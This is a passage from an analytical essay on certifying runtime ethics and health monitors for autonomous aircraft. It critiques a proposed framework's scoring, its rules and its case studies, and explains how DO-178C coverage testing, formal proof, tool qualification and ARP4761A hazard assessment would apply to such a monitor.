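Here f(a) describes the action by features such as its path and distance from risk zones, and f_norm describes behaviour that designers regard as normal. If D(a) is too high, the module flags a "bias anomaly". But unusual actions are not necessarily wrong. The article's own example treats ditching in a lake as the right choice for an air taxi, even though it is far from normal.

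Finally, the module scores the actions that remain:

score(a) = w_s × S_passengers(a) + w_p × S_public(a) − λ × R_violations(a).

The two S terms are safety indices, the R term counts breaches of softer rules, and the weights w_s, w_p and λ set how much each term matters. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) similarly separates "hard ethics", which limits what a system may do, from "soft ethics", which concerns the choices left within those limits. It argues that several of those choices may be ethically defensible and that regulation alone cannot prescribe one. Khan and Yairi's score nevertheless selects one, and which one it selects depends on the weights.

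An event manager then combines the alerts from both modules, using these rules:

| Health alert | Ethics alert | Action |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Continue the mission |
| Critical | None | Return to base or make a controlled emergency landing |
| None | Critical | Override the decision, for example by diverting around a no-fly zone |
| Critical | Critical | Put safety of life first, abort the mission, return to base and alert a human |
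| Moderate | Moderate | Continue with reduced goals and closer monitoring |

With three levels for each alert there are nine combinations, and the table covers five. The article's pseudocode, an outline of the program, handles the rest. If only one alert is critical, that alert determines the response. If neither is, the event manager chooses the action with the highest utility:

U(a) = α × S_phys(a) + β × S_eth(a) − γ × R_conflict(a).

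The terms represent physical safety, ethical compliance and conflicts between the two, again with adjustable weights. If both alerts are critical, the event manager uses a fixed order of priority: safety of life, legal compliance, preservation of the system, mission goals and efficiency. A higher priority always prevails, so no gain in efficiency can justify breaking the law.

This order conflicts with the shield. An aircraft without thrust whose only reachable runway lies beyond a no-fly zone should cross the zone, because safety of life ranks above legal compliance. But C₁ has no emergency exception, so the shield blocks the route before the event manager can apply the order. C₃ is also flawed because it depends on the aircraft's condition, not the proposed action. Once the probability of failure passes the limit, every action violates C₃, including an emergency landing.

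The article also describes the shield in two incompatible ways. In its formula and step-by-step algorithm, an acceptable proposal passes through unchanged, but in its pseudocode, the shield discards even an acceptable proposal if another action scores higher. Such a shield makes the decision itself, and its developers would have to show that it chooses well, which is much harder than showing that it recognises forbidden actions.

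Designers can instead write exceptions into each rule, where a reviewer could read them directly. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, do this for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. If a patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. If the patient did too few repetitions, it offers encouragement instead, and if it has already done that, it asks what the patient wants. If the exercises have caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse. When several exceptions apply, the robot follows the last one in the list. A no-fly rule could similarly have an exception that lets the aircraft enter the zone to save the people on board, followed by another that keeps it out if there are crowds below.

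### The field or the lake

The main case concerns an electric air taxi, which the journal's abstract calls an eVTOL, an aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Ten seconds into the scenario, a rotor develops a fault and the battery starts to drain rapidly. The aircraft can reach a nearby suburban field or a more distant lake. The field gives the passengers a better chance of survival but endangers people on the ground. At 10.1 seconds the AI chooses the field, and at 12 seconds the ethics module redirects the aircraft to the lake.

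| | Field | Lake |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger survival | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Public safety | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Penalty for exposing bystanders | 0.3 | 0 |
| Score printed in the article | 0.55 | 0.875 |
| Score recalculated from the formula | 0.40 | 0.875 |

Khan and Yairi give passengers and the public equal weights of 0.5 and subtract the penalty in full. Their printed score for the field is wrong:

field: 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.3 = 0.40

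lake: 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95 − 0 = 0.875.

The printed 0.55 would be correct if the penalty were halved to 0.15, but the formula in this example does not halve it. The lake ranks first either way, but the mistake would matter in certification, because a tester who used the printed value as the expected result would reject a program that calculated the score correctly.

The equal weights turn out to have no influence on the choice. Let w be the weight on passengers and 1 − w the weight on the public. Without the penalty, the scores are

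field: 0.90w + 0.50(1 − w) = 0.50 + 0.40w

lake: 0.80w + 0.95(1 − w) = 0.95 − 0.15w.

Without the penalty, the field wins if w is greater than 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82, which means giving passengers more than about four and a half times the weight of the public. With the penalty of 0.3, w would have to exceed 0.75 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.36, which is impossible because the weights sum to one. Even if only the passengers counted, the field would lead by just 0.10 before the penalty, so the lake wins with any penalty above 0.10.

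The article gives no reason for setting the penalty at 0.3. The penalty is for exposing bystanders to risk, which the public-safety index already covers, so the score counts the same danger twice. An extra penalty may be justified, since passengers accept some risk by boarding and people in a field do not, but a designer would have to state that intention and justify the penalty's size.

People who approve such a formula can easily miss such a consequence. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a simulated smart home that was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate its occupants during a fire at night. The model valued the occupants' safety at +10 and the lights at −1, because lights use electricity. The program followed a version of the "principle of double effect", which forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. People needed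 the light to get out, so the program treated the lights as a forbidden means and did not evacuate the house. Each entry in the model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher conclude that approval by the people affected cannot replace verification.

The inputs to the landing score are uncertain too. A bar chart in Khan and Yairi's article shows the risk of public harm as 0.3 for the field and zero for the lake. If public safety is one minus that risk, the indices should be 0.70 and 1.00, not 0.50 and 0.95. With the chart's values and no penalty, the field would score higher than the lake if passengers had a weight above 0.75.

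Neither version includes the number of people at risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the chart's risks are the chance of death for each person exposed. With four passengers and one person in the field, the expected number of deaths is

field: 4 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.30 = 0.7

lake: 4 × 0.20 + 1 × 0 = 0.8.

On this measure the field is slightly better. If ten people are in the field, its expected deaths rise to 3.4, and the lake is much better. The article's score would be the same in both cases.

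Tekaslan and Atkins (2026), in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, give an example of what more realistic inputs might be. They simulated engine failures in a Cessna 182, a small single-engine aeroplane, around Washington, D.C. Their planner estimates risk on the ground from a map of population density and finds busy airspace from historical flight tracks. It measures risk in the air by how long a path stays in or near traffic corridors and no-fly zones. If the path has to cross a corridor, the planner minimises the crossing time. When it considered only the airspace, it took an average of 2.9 seconds to produce a path on a laptop. Although a population map cannot show whether a field is empty on a given afternoon, an authority can at least check the map and challenge the calculation.

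### Lives of equal rank

The priority order does not settle the landing case, because passengers and bystanders both fall under safety of life. The table's action for two critical alerts does not either, because neither the field nor the lake is the aircraft's base.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, provide a mathematical account of the problem. They developed their "rulebooks" for self-driving cars. Each rule r assigns an outcome a number for how badly it breaks the rule, such as the kinetic energy a collision transfers to human bodies. If two rules have equal rank, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y only if it does no worse on both:

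r₁(x) ≤ r₁(y) and r₂(x) ≤ r₂(y).

The field is better for the passengers but worse for the public, so the two rules alone don't determine which site the aircraft should choose. Censi and colleagues let the designer settle the choice by ranking one rule above the other or by combining the two, for instance in a weighted sum.

Strict ranking leads to extreme results because a lower-ranked rule matters only when the higher-ranked one produces a tie. If passengers come first, the system chooses the field however great the danger to the public. If the public comes first, it chooses the lake even if the passengers have almost no chance of surviving there. A weighted sum avoids both extremes, but the priority order does not specify how to weigh one group's safety against the other's. Whoever has the authority to set the weights therefore decides a tradeoff that the order appears to settle.

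Uncrewed aircraft are an easier case, because they have no one on board whose life must be weighed against the lives of people on the ground. Dennis and Fisher describe an uncrewed aircraft that had to choose among an empty field, an empty road, a field with power lines and a field containing people. They ranked the possible harms from worst to least bad as harm to people, harm to animals, damage to the aircraft and damage to property. They then used model checking, which examines every possible run of a modelled program, to test the aircraft's choice for every combination of available sites. For example, the aircraft would land on the road only if the empty field was unavailable. A certification authority might value such exhaustive evidence, but the method works here because the designers could list all the options and agree on the right answer for each.

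Luuk van Dijk, the founder of the Swiss flight-control company Daedalean, told Flying magazine that "we should not have a system that has to choose" whom to kill on every landing. He argued that an automated pilot can keep an emergency plan ready throughout the flight, and that an aircraft has more room than a car to avoid what it sees. Planning ahead could make conflicts like the one between the field and the lake rarer. An air taxi over a dense city may still lose power where landing at any reachable site would endanger someone, so its designers have to decide beforehand what it will do.

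### The wildfire drone

In the second case, a drone flies about 70 kilometres from its base to watch a wildfire while its fuel pump deteriorates. The longer it stays, the more useful data it collects. The health module issues a warning when the probability of pump failure reaches 50 per cent and a critical alert at 80 per cent. The log records the warning at T=60, an order to return at T=80 and a safe landing at T=102, without giving a unit of time.

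These times do not fit the article's own failure curve, which is

P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt).

If the probability is 50 per cent at T=60, then λ = ln 2 ÷ 60, or about 0.0116. The time at which it reaches 80 per cent is therefore

t = ln 5 ÷ λ = 60 × (ln 5 ÷ ln 2) ≈ 139.

The curve gives only about 60 per cent at T=80 and 69 per cent at landing, so the critical alert should not have occurred during the flight. Choosing λ to give 80 per cent at T=80 would instead put the warning at about T=34, so no single value of λ fits both entries in the log.

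The curve is also the wrong kind of model for a deteriorating pump. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in its engineering statistics handbook, gives the same formula and shows that the failure rate is constant. Under this model, a pump that has survived to T=80 is no more likely to fail in the next minute than a new one. The modelled pump does not wear, so a health monitor has no decline to detect. A realistic model would need a failure rate that rises as the pump ages.

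The 80 per cent figure also overstates the danger at the moment of the override. It is the probability, estimated at the start of the mission, that the pump will have failed by then. But the drone is still flying, so its pump has not failed. The remaining danger is that it will fail on the way home. With the value of λ that fits the warning, the probability of failure during the 22 time units of the return flight is 1 − e^(−22λ), or about 22 per cent.

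The case adds little to the argument for an ethics module. Under the arbitration table, a critical health alert alone sends the drone home. The ethics module's rule is also faulty, because it orders a return to base when the pump's predicted life is too short for the trip. Khan and Yairi had planned to use this case to test a conflict in which the health module recommends an immediate diversion and the ethics module rejects it because the route crosses a restricted civilian zone, but in the case they report, both modules recommend returning to base.

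### Ten drones near a no-fly zone

In the third case, ten drones fly near a temporary no-fly zone, such as one around an emergency site. Drone 6 has a satellite-navigation fault and drifts towards the zone. The log records the fault at T=210, a veto at T=214 and a change of heading at T=215.

The simulated health module detects the drift by comparing each drone's reported position with its true position, which is available only in simulation. A drone in flight would need an independent measurement, such as a radar track or a second navigation system, and the monitor would be only as reliable as that source. As written, the veto rule applies when a drone is inside the zone, although the log records the incursion as "prevented". To prevent an incursion, the monitor would have to check where the drone is about to go.

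The article then measures how evenly the drones share the time spent close to the boundary. For drone j,

F_j = (time drone j spends near the zone) ÷ (total time all the drones spend near it).

With ten drones, an equal share is 0.1. If nine drones each spent 10 seconds near the boundary and drone 6 spent 60, drone 6's share would be 60 ÷ 150, or 0.4. An engineer who noticed this after the flight might find the navigation fault or give the drone a different task.

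F is a useful diagnostic, but its connection to ethics is weak. Khan and Yairi interpret fairness here as "operational equity", meaning a balanced distribution of mission losses and exposure to hazards, and do not suggest that drones have moral claims. An equal share may still be bad, because F is 0.1 for every drone whether each spends ten seconds or an hour near the zone. F also leaves out the people below. If the drones spent equal time near the zone but all flew over the same street, F would not reflect the unequal burden on its residents.

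### The evidence and its limits

The abstract reports better evidence than these three cases, from Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a scenario many times with randomly varied conditions. In these simulations, the combined system "consistently reduced combined integrity losses" (missed failures plus ethical violations) compared with health monitoring or ethics monitoring alone. The abstract also reports that logging added only a modest delay.

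The body of the article does not contain the data behind either claim. It does not state the number of runs, what varied between them, or the results for the two simpler systems. It also gives no measured logging delay, and its general figures for blockchain speed come from earlier research. Each case study reports a single sequence of events. Khan and Yairi identify the lack of quantitative comparisons as a gap in the field, and they offer their code and simulations on request.

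Even with full data, the chosen measure would favour the combined system. That system should miss less than either monitor alone, because a health monitor with no ethical rules can prevent violations of them only by accident, and an ethics monitor with no health data cannot detect a failing pump. The measure also ignores false overrides, so a monitor that cancelled every flight would have no missed failures or ethical violations and would get a perfect score.

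Other researchers have published stronger tests of parts of the idea. De Sanctis and colleagues evaluated their rule enforcement in simulation and on a real robot, and found that it added negligible execution time. Tekaslan and Atkins compared their landing planner statistically with an established geometric method and published their software and data. Neither project combines health forecasts with ethical rules in an aircraft, so the benefit of combining them has not been demonstrated.

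Khan and Yairi acknowledge several problems with their proposal. Running the health analysis, the ethics checks and the logging together could overload an aircraft's computers and slow its controls. An oversensitive ethics module could interfere too often, and a false health alert could abort a mission that would have gone well. Their rules are simple, and the module could miss an unethical action that nobody had thought to write a rule against. They also ask whose ethics a worldwide system should follow, since countries differ in how they weigh one risk against another. A permanent record that an AI considered an "unethical" option might create legal trouble if someone took it out of context. They conclude that none of these problems seems insurmountable.

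They argue for certification much more briefly than they describe the framework. They observe that existing standards cover health data and some aspects of AI ethics separately, but that none combines them. They propose a "Standard for Ethical PHM in Autonomous Systems", potentially "extending DO-178C (software certification) or ARP4761 (safety assessment) to include AI decision monitoring". They do not say which objectives or methods would change, what assurance level the monitor would need, or how an applicant would justify the weights.

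The two documents that the proposal suggests extending, DO-178C or ARP4761, also have different purposes. An extension of DO-178C could help a developer show that the landing score follows its formula, and would have exposed the error in the printed 0.55. An extension of ARP4761 could address what happens to people if the monitor sends an aircraft to the wrong site. Neither extension would establish that 0.3 is the right penalty for endangering bystanders. That penalty is a system requirement, so it falls under ARP4754B, which the proposal does not mention.

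## What DO-178C can show about a decision monitor

The extension of DO-178C that Khan and Yairi suggest may be unnecessary. A monitor that applies fixed rules is ordinary software. Developers can already show that ordinary software meets DO-178C, so an authority could approve the monitor on the same kind of evidence.

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that most existing standards hardly address autonomy. This matters less for DO-178C than it might seem, because developers who follow it check a program against its requirements, whatever the program controls. They would check a rule that rejects a landing site in the same way as a rule that closes a fuel valve. The harder questions are whether the requirements are right and whether every part of the monitor is a fixed rule.

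### Autoland as a precedent

Certified software already chooses where an aeroplane lands in an emergency. Garmin's Autoland takes over when someone presses a button, the pilot has not interacted with the aircraft for some time, or the cabin loses pressure. It selects an airport using criteria Garmin fixed beforehand, flies there, announces itself by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. The citation for a 2020 aviation award, quoted in King Air Magazine, called Autoland "the world's first certified autonomous system" of its kind.

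Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, according to Garmin, as reported in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a twin-engine King Air with two pilots on board lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged automatically, chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed there safely.

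Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio, although both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. The operator told AIN that the pilots left the system engaged because of cloud, ice, mountains, the unexplained pressure loss and Autoland's all-or-nothing design, and that they were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator blamed the system's automatic messages for the false reports, but also said that the system had performed exactly as expected. The false message therefore looks like a result of the design rather than a programming fault. The specification apparently did not provide for a conscious crew that chose not to intervene.

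Autoland is good evidence that an authority will approve conventional software to choose a landing place, but weaker evidence that it would approve a decision monitor for an airliner. The King Air is a small aeroplane, and large airliners must meet stricter rules. Autoland also chooses among airports, so it does not have to weigh the risk to its passengers against the risk to people in a field, and it takes over from a pilot instead of checking another computer's proposal.

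### Evidence for a level A monitor

A monitor that could send an airliner to a fatal landing would need to meet DO-178C level A. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues say in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* that developers must build the monitor to the highest level that the monitored function requires.

DO-178C lists objectives but seldom gives the reasons for them. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), written for the FAA, reconstructs the underlying argument. In this argument, software is acceptably safe if its requirements correctly refine the system requirements assigned to it and the finished program satisfies the software requirements. A supporting argument covers planning, version control, quality assurance and checks on the verification itself. Holloway and Graydon report that the committee behind DO-178C broadly agreed on the objectives but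 much less on the reasons for them.

Suppose a system requirement is that the monitor must block any route through a no-fly zone. The developers first write a high-level software requirement, perhaps that the program shall compare every part of the proposed route with every active zone. They then write low-level requirements for the geometry, the coordinate format and the response to missing zone data, in enough detail for a programmer to code from them directly. Reviewers check that each set of requirements is accurate, consistent and compliant with the set above it.

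Developers can find requirements that nobody implemented by tracing from the requirements to the code. Tracing from the code back to the requirements also lets them find functions that nobody requested, such as a switch left over from debugging that turns the veto off.

Testers derive their tests from the requirements instead of the code. According to *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a tester who works from the code tends to treat its actual output as the expected output, and cannot discover a requirement that the programmer forgot. The tests must include both normal inputs and abnormal ones, such as a zone whose boundary does not close.

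At the higher levels, developers must also meet many objectives with independence, meaning that someone other than the author checks the work. An independent reviewer may notice that the programmer misunderstood the no-fly rule. But the reviewer compares the code with the written rule, so independence offers less protection if the rule itself is wrong.

### Coverage of a three-condition veto

After running the tests, developers measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercised. Hayhurst and colleagues' tutorial covers the previous edition, DO-178B, but the main coverage criteria are the same in DO-178C. At levels A to C, the tests must execute every statement. At levels A and B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition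 in a decision can independently change the decision's outcome.

Khan and Yairi's three hard constraints make a suitable example. Let Z mean that the aircraft would enter a no-fly zone, B that the risk to bystanders exceeds its limit, and F that the predicted probability of equipment failure exceeds its limit. The monitor's rule is then

block = Z or B or F.

Three conditions have 2³ = 8 combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

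| Test | Z: no-fly zone | B: bystander risk | F: equipment failure | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | False | False | Accept |
| 2 | True | False | False | Block |
| 3 | False | True | False | Block |
| 4 | False | False | True | Block |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in Z, and the result changes, so Z affects the decision by itself. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 1 and 4 for F. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy the level B criterion, because the decision comes out both ways, even though neither risk limit had caused a veto. The full set also catches likely mistakes. For example, if the programmer typed "and" in place of the first "or", the program would accept the route in test 2, and the test would fail.

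In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, whereas n independent conditions have 2ⁿ combinations. For 36 inputs, a case that Hayhurst and colleagues set as an exercise, a computer running 100 tests a second would need

2³⁶ ÷ 100 ≈ 687 million seconds,

or almost 22 years, to try every combination. MC/DC would require at least 37 tests. Such long decisions are rare, but Hayhurst and colleagues cite a sample of level A airborne software that contained two with 36 or more conditions.

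MC/DC cannot reveal a condition that is missing from both the requirement and the code, such as the no-fly rule's emergency exception. Without the exception, the monitor still passes test 2 and coverage is complete. Adding it would give the rule four conditions, which would need at least five tests.

### Proof and qualified tools

Even a well-chosen set of tests tries only a few of the routes an aircraft could propose. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, covers formal methods, in which developers describe software in a language with an exact mathematical meaning and prove statements about it. A proof could establish that, within its stated assumptions, the monitor blocks every route that crosses a zone. According to Torens and colleagues, a supplement lets an applicant drop or replace particular DO-178C objectives by meeting additional ones. Some tests on the aircraft's computer are still necessary,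 because a proof about the code does not establish that the hardware runs it properly.

Torens and colleagues describe a flight monitor that developers could build in this way. Many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, but these reports can be wrong or forged. The monitor compares them with measurements from a sensor on its own aircraft before a collision-avoidance function may rely on them. Torens and colleagues wrote the monitor's rules in RTLola, a formal language for monitoring streams of data. Before generating a program, the RTLola software proves that the rules have one unambiguous result, finds a safe order for evaluating them and calculates the memory they need. It then translates the rules into Rust code and labels each block with its requirement. Torens and colleagues also cite earlier work on verified translation, which adds a proof that the Rust program follows the RTLola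 rules.

One of the published RTLola rules contains a mistake that none of these checks would catch. The written requirement limits the bearing error to 0.8 degrees when the other aircraft is more than 14 nautical miles away, but the RTLola version raises the alarm when the error is 0.8 degrees or less, instead of when it is greater. The checks would miss this because the reversed rule is still unambiguous and fits in memory, and a verified translation would preserve it. A tester working from the written requirement would find the mistake with a single test, because in this case the requirement is correct.

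A translator can also introduce errors. DO-330 provides guidance for qualifying tools, which means showing that people can rely on a tool's output without repeating the checks it replaces. The five qualification levels run from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5. A tool that generates airborne code meets the first of three criteria because it could insert an error into the software that flies. For level A software, such a tool needs TQL-1. A tool that only measures coverage can fail to reveal an error but cannot insert one, so it can qualify at a lower level.

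Torens and colleagues leave tool qualification for later work and propose that people review and test the generated code in the traditional way. Yet for several objectives, such as the compliance of the code with its low-level requirements, they give automated translation as the reason the objective is met. That reasoning is sound only if the translator is qualified or somebody checks its output, as another of their examples illustrates. The RTLola formula for the bearing error is

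arctan(370.4 ÷ (range − 370.4)),

but the Rust line printed for it calculates

(370.4 ÷ range) − arctan(370.4).

At a range of 3,704 metres (two nautical miles), the formula gives about 6.3 degrees, while the Rust line gives about −84 degrees. Someone may have introduced the error when preparing the excerpt for publication, but an unqualified translator could make the same error, and a reviewer would have to find it.

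### A correct program for a wrong rule

In both RTLola examples, developers can find the mistake by comparing one description of the monitor with a correct one above it. Khan and Yairi's return-to-base rule is harder to catch because the mistake is in the top description. The rule orders a drone home if

P(failure) ≥ θ and TTB > RUL,

where θ is a limit on the probability of failure, TTB is the time the drone needs to reach its base, and RUL is the remaining useful life of a deteriorating part, such as the fuel pump.

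Suppose the drone is 20 minutes from base and the probability of failure is above the limit. If the pump has 25 minutes left, the drone can get home in time, but the monitor lets the mission continue because 20 is not greater than 25. If the pump has 15 minutes left, the monitor orders a return, and the pump fails five minutes before the drone would reach base.

One can defend the rule in part. The remaining life is only an estimate, and the pump may outlast it. If the monitor checks continuously, it will also notice as soon as TTB overtakes RUL, when the predicted shortfall is only a few seconds. But the drone then has no margin for a headwind. The shortfall can also grow unnoticed, because the monitor gives no order until the probability of failure reaches its limit. A sensible rule would include a safety margin M:

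- If RUL > TTB + M, continue the mission.
- If TTB < RUL ≤ TTB + M, return to base.
- If RUL ≤ TTB, land at a safe site that is closer than the base.

Now suppose that Khan and Yairi's version becomes a system requirement. The software developers copy it into a high-level requirement and add low-level requirements for calculating the time to base from distance and speed. A programmer then writes the decision in one line:

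if (p_fail >= limit && time_to_base > remaining_life) command = RETURN;

The line traces to the low-level requirements, which trace to the high-level requirement and the system requirement. There is no surplus code. With two conditions, the testers need three cases for MC/DC. Here the limit is 0.8, and the times are in minutes:

| Probability of failure | Time to base | Remaining life | Expected under the requirement | Program's output | Better action |
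|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 20 | 15 | Return | Return | Land closer |
| 0.85 | 20 | 25 | Continue | Continue | Return |
| 0.60 | 20 | 15 | Continue | Continue | Land closer |

The program passes all three tests, and coverage is complete. An independent reviewer can confirm that the requirements, code and tests agree. A formal proof could extend this result to every possible input. The monitor would then satisfy the software objectives even though its response is wrong in all three cases.

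Holloway and Graydon warn of this outcome. Software can be correct without being safe, and developers can treat correctness and safety as equivalent in aircraft certification only because a separate process is supposed to supply requirements that are adequate for safety. Holloway and Graydon also wonder how long that process can remain separate from software development as software takes on more functions and becomes more entangled with the rest of the system. The drone's rule already depends on the pump, the wind and the nearest safe site, which a software specialist may know little about.

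Developers would probably catch the same mistake if it arose in the high-level software requirements. Suppose the system requirement said that the drone shall start its return while the pump's remaining life still exceeds the time to base, but a high-level software requirement reversed the comparison. Under DO-178C, reviewers must check that high-level requirements comply with the system requirements, so they should notice the contradiction. Whether the software objectives expose the mistake therefore depends on who made it and at what stage.

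Stating the purpose this way also makes formal proof more useful. A developer could use a prover to check whether the time to base is shorter than the remaining life whenever the monitor orders a return. The proof would fail because the rule guarantees the opposite, but someone would still have to think of the right property to check. Brat and Pai recommend that developers state safety properties precisely, in formal logic if possible, and that they assure the correctness of a monitor's specification as rigorously as its criticality demands.

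Software reviewers would have a better chance with a second version of the rule, which appears in Khan and Yairi's wildfire case. There the drone returns if

RUL < D_return,

which compares a time with a distance. If the pump has an hour left and the base is 70 kilometres away, a program working in minutes finds that 60 is less than 70 and orders a return. A program working in seconds finds that 3,600 is not less than 70 and continues. Neither calculation uses the drone's speed. At 140 kilometres an hour, it would need 30 minutes to get home. A reviewer who checks whether the requirement is accurate and unambiguous should reject it without knowing anything about pumps.

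### Learned scores, explanations and weights

The monitor described so far uses fixed rules, but Khan and Yairi's health module may use an autoencoder, a type of neural network, and may also learn its alarm threshold from data. Developers can specify and test the arithmetic that compares a score with a threshold, but they cannot trace the network's weights to requirements. High structural coverage would also reveal little about the network's behaviour, which depends mainly on those weights.

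A learned component can also undermine a fixed rule that uses its output. The veto on failure risk and the return-to-base order both use predictions from the health module. If a trained network wrongly predicts that a failing pump has ten hours left, even a corrected return rule will keep the drone on its mission. Developers could use the learned score only for maintenance alerts and base the veto on conventional measurements such as fuel pressure. They would lose some early warnings but could certify the veto as ordinary software. Khan and Yairi are instead exploring ethics modules that adapt through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward.

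Their design also attaches explanations to the monitor's decisions with SHAP, a technique that divides the credit for one output among the inputs. In their example, the monitor overrides a route because of a no-fly zone, and the explanation lists wind speed at +0.31, confidence in the satellite position at −0.22 and map data at +0.18. Such figures may help an engineer investigate a learned planner, but they cannot replace tracing, which links the code to the reason somebody wrote it. Applied to the faulty return rule, SHAP could correctly attribute the order to the time to base and the remaining life without showing that the comparison was backwards.

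If SHAP runs on the aircraft, it also becomes airborne software. Khan and Yairi acknowledge that SHAP can be slow to compute. The developers would have to show that the monitor still responds in time in the worst case, or separate the two programs so that a slow explanation cannot delay a veto.

Adjustable weights fit more easily within DO-178C. Developers may store them in a parameter data item, a file that changes how a program behaves without changing its code. One objective is to show that this file is "correct and complete". If the approved weights for passengers and the public are both 0.5, a checker can confirm that the file contains those numbers and that the program uses them properly.

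A small change to the file can still reverse a decision. In the air-taxi case without the bystander penalty, raising the passenger weight from 0.80 to 0.85 switches the landing site from the lake to the field, with no change to the code. Testers can verify either result against the formula, but they need an approved requirement to determine which weight is correct.

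## What ARP4761A can show about a monitored decision

A developer can satisfy DO-178C and still give a monitor the wrong weight or rule. Engineers use ARP4761A to work out how such a mistake could harm people. After the functional hazard assessment comes the preliminary system safety assessment, in which they analyse the proposed design, often with a fault tree, and give each part a share of the allowed risk. They use common-cause analysis to look for events that could make several parts fail at once. In the final system safety assessment, they check that the finished aeroplane meets the targets they set earlier.

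### Bad decisions without broken parts

For the landing-site function, the hazard assessment now has to cover the monitor as well as the network that proposes sites. Fenn and colleagues describe a set of guidewords that prompt analysts to think of ways in which software can go wrong. Applied to a decision monitor during a glide with both pilots unconscious, they give this list:

| Guideword | The monitor's mistake | Possible result |
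|---|---|---|
| Omission | It accepts a field crossed by power lines | The aeroplane hits the lines |
| Commission | It blocks a good field | The aeroplane heads for a worse site, or has none |
| Early | It rejects a field before the camera has a clear view | The aeroplane gives up a usable site |
| Late | It rejects a bad field when no other is still within reach | The aeroplane lands short of the replacement |
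| Value | It substitutes a site with the wrong coordinates | The aeroplane lands on a road |

Any of these five could kill several people, so the engineers would have to treat each as potentially catastrophic. Fenn and colleagues think analysts may need more guidewords for AI.

The list does not depend on what caused the mistake, which is useful because the cause can be hard to classify. Suppose the network and the monitor both classify floodwater as grass. No component has stopped working, so this hardly fits the FAA's definition of a failure, and nobody can identify a faulty line of code. But errors as well as failures can cause a failure condition, and the FAA also tells applicants to consider "normal system responses to unusual and abnormal external factors". A landing in a flooded field therefore belongs in the hazard assessment even if every part worked as designed.

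A choice that follows its approved requirements but still looks wrong afterwards is harder to assess. If an air taxi's weights direct it to a lake after a rotor failure and two passengers drown, one reviewer may call the weights a requirements error and another may call the deaths an unavoidable result of the failure. ARP4761A lets engineers trace the consequences of each choice, but it does not define an unacceptable choice. Engineers need that definition before they can estimate how often the aircraft makes such a choice.

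### Harm to people on the ground

If the air taxi chooses the field instead, bystanders are also at risk. When the FAA last revised its safety rules, Gulfstream and two trade associations asked it to define a hazardous failure condition by harm to "occupants" instead of "persons". They objected that "persons" would extend the analysis to people outside the aircraft. The FAA refused and confirmed that it meant to include people who are not on board. It pointed out that EASA uses "occupants" in its definition but also tells applicants in its guidance to consider other people where relevant.

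The wording of the American rule therefore covers a family picnicking in a field. But the FAA's examples include only ground crew and mechanics, so an applicant whose function might land an aircraft among members of the public would need to agree with the authority on how to count them.

The grades are also coarse. Canada's authority wanted any death to count as catastrophic, but the FAA followed long-standing practice and kept the threshold at two. A landing that kills one bystander could therefore be graded hazardous, while a second death would make it catastrophic and its target a hundred times stricter. The grades do not distinguish between the field and the lake in Khan and Yairi's example, because a landing at either could kill at least two people.

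In Europe, operators of many higher-risk drone flights use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The operator first assesses the risk to people on the ground, assigning the flight a ground-risk class based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people under the route. Using a parachute or flying when fewer people are about may lower the class. The operator then combines the class with the risk of a mid-air collision to determine how much evidence the authority will require.

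This method would distinguish an empty field from a crowded one, whereas the aeroplane severity grades separate outcomes by number of deaths only at the boundary between one death and two. But it is mainly for deciding before take-off whether and where a drone may fly. A designer could use its population maps in a landing monitor, but would still need a rule for an emergency in which landing at any reachable site would endanger someone.

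### A fault tree for missed detections

Once the engineers have graded the hazards, they can draw a fault tree, with the failure condition at the top and the events that could cause it below. If two independent events must both happen, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If either event is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when both are small.

All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the manufacturer lets the network choose routes and diversions throughout the flight, and it proposes a catastrophic choice once in 10,000 flight hours. The aeroplane carries out that choice only if the monitor misses it:

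rate of catastrophe = 10⁻⁴ per hour × P(missed detection).

To meet the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the monitor may miss no more than

10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵,

or one bad choice in 100,000. The FAA accepts a calculated result up to three times the target as "on the order of" one in a billion, so one miss in about 33,000 might pass.

A monitor can greatly reduce the testing needed, but only if testers construct bad choices for it to catch. To show a miss rate of 10⁻⁵ with 95 per cent confidence, they need about 300,000 bad choices without a miss, and a simulator could run that many. If they waited for the network to produce those choices in normal operation, at one per 10,000 hours, they would need three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system directly for a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. The result from constructed choices is reliable only to the extent that they match the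 bad choices the network would really make.

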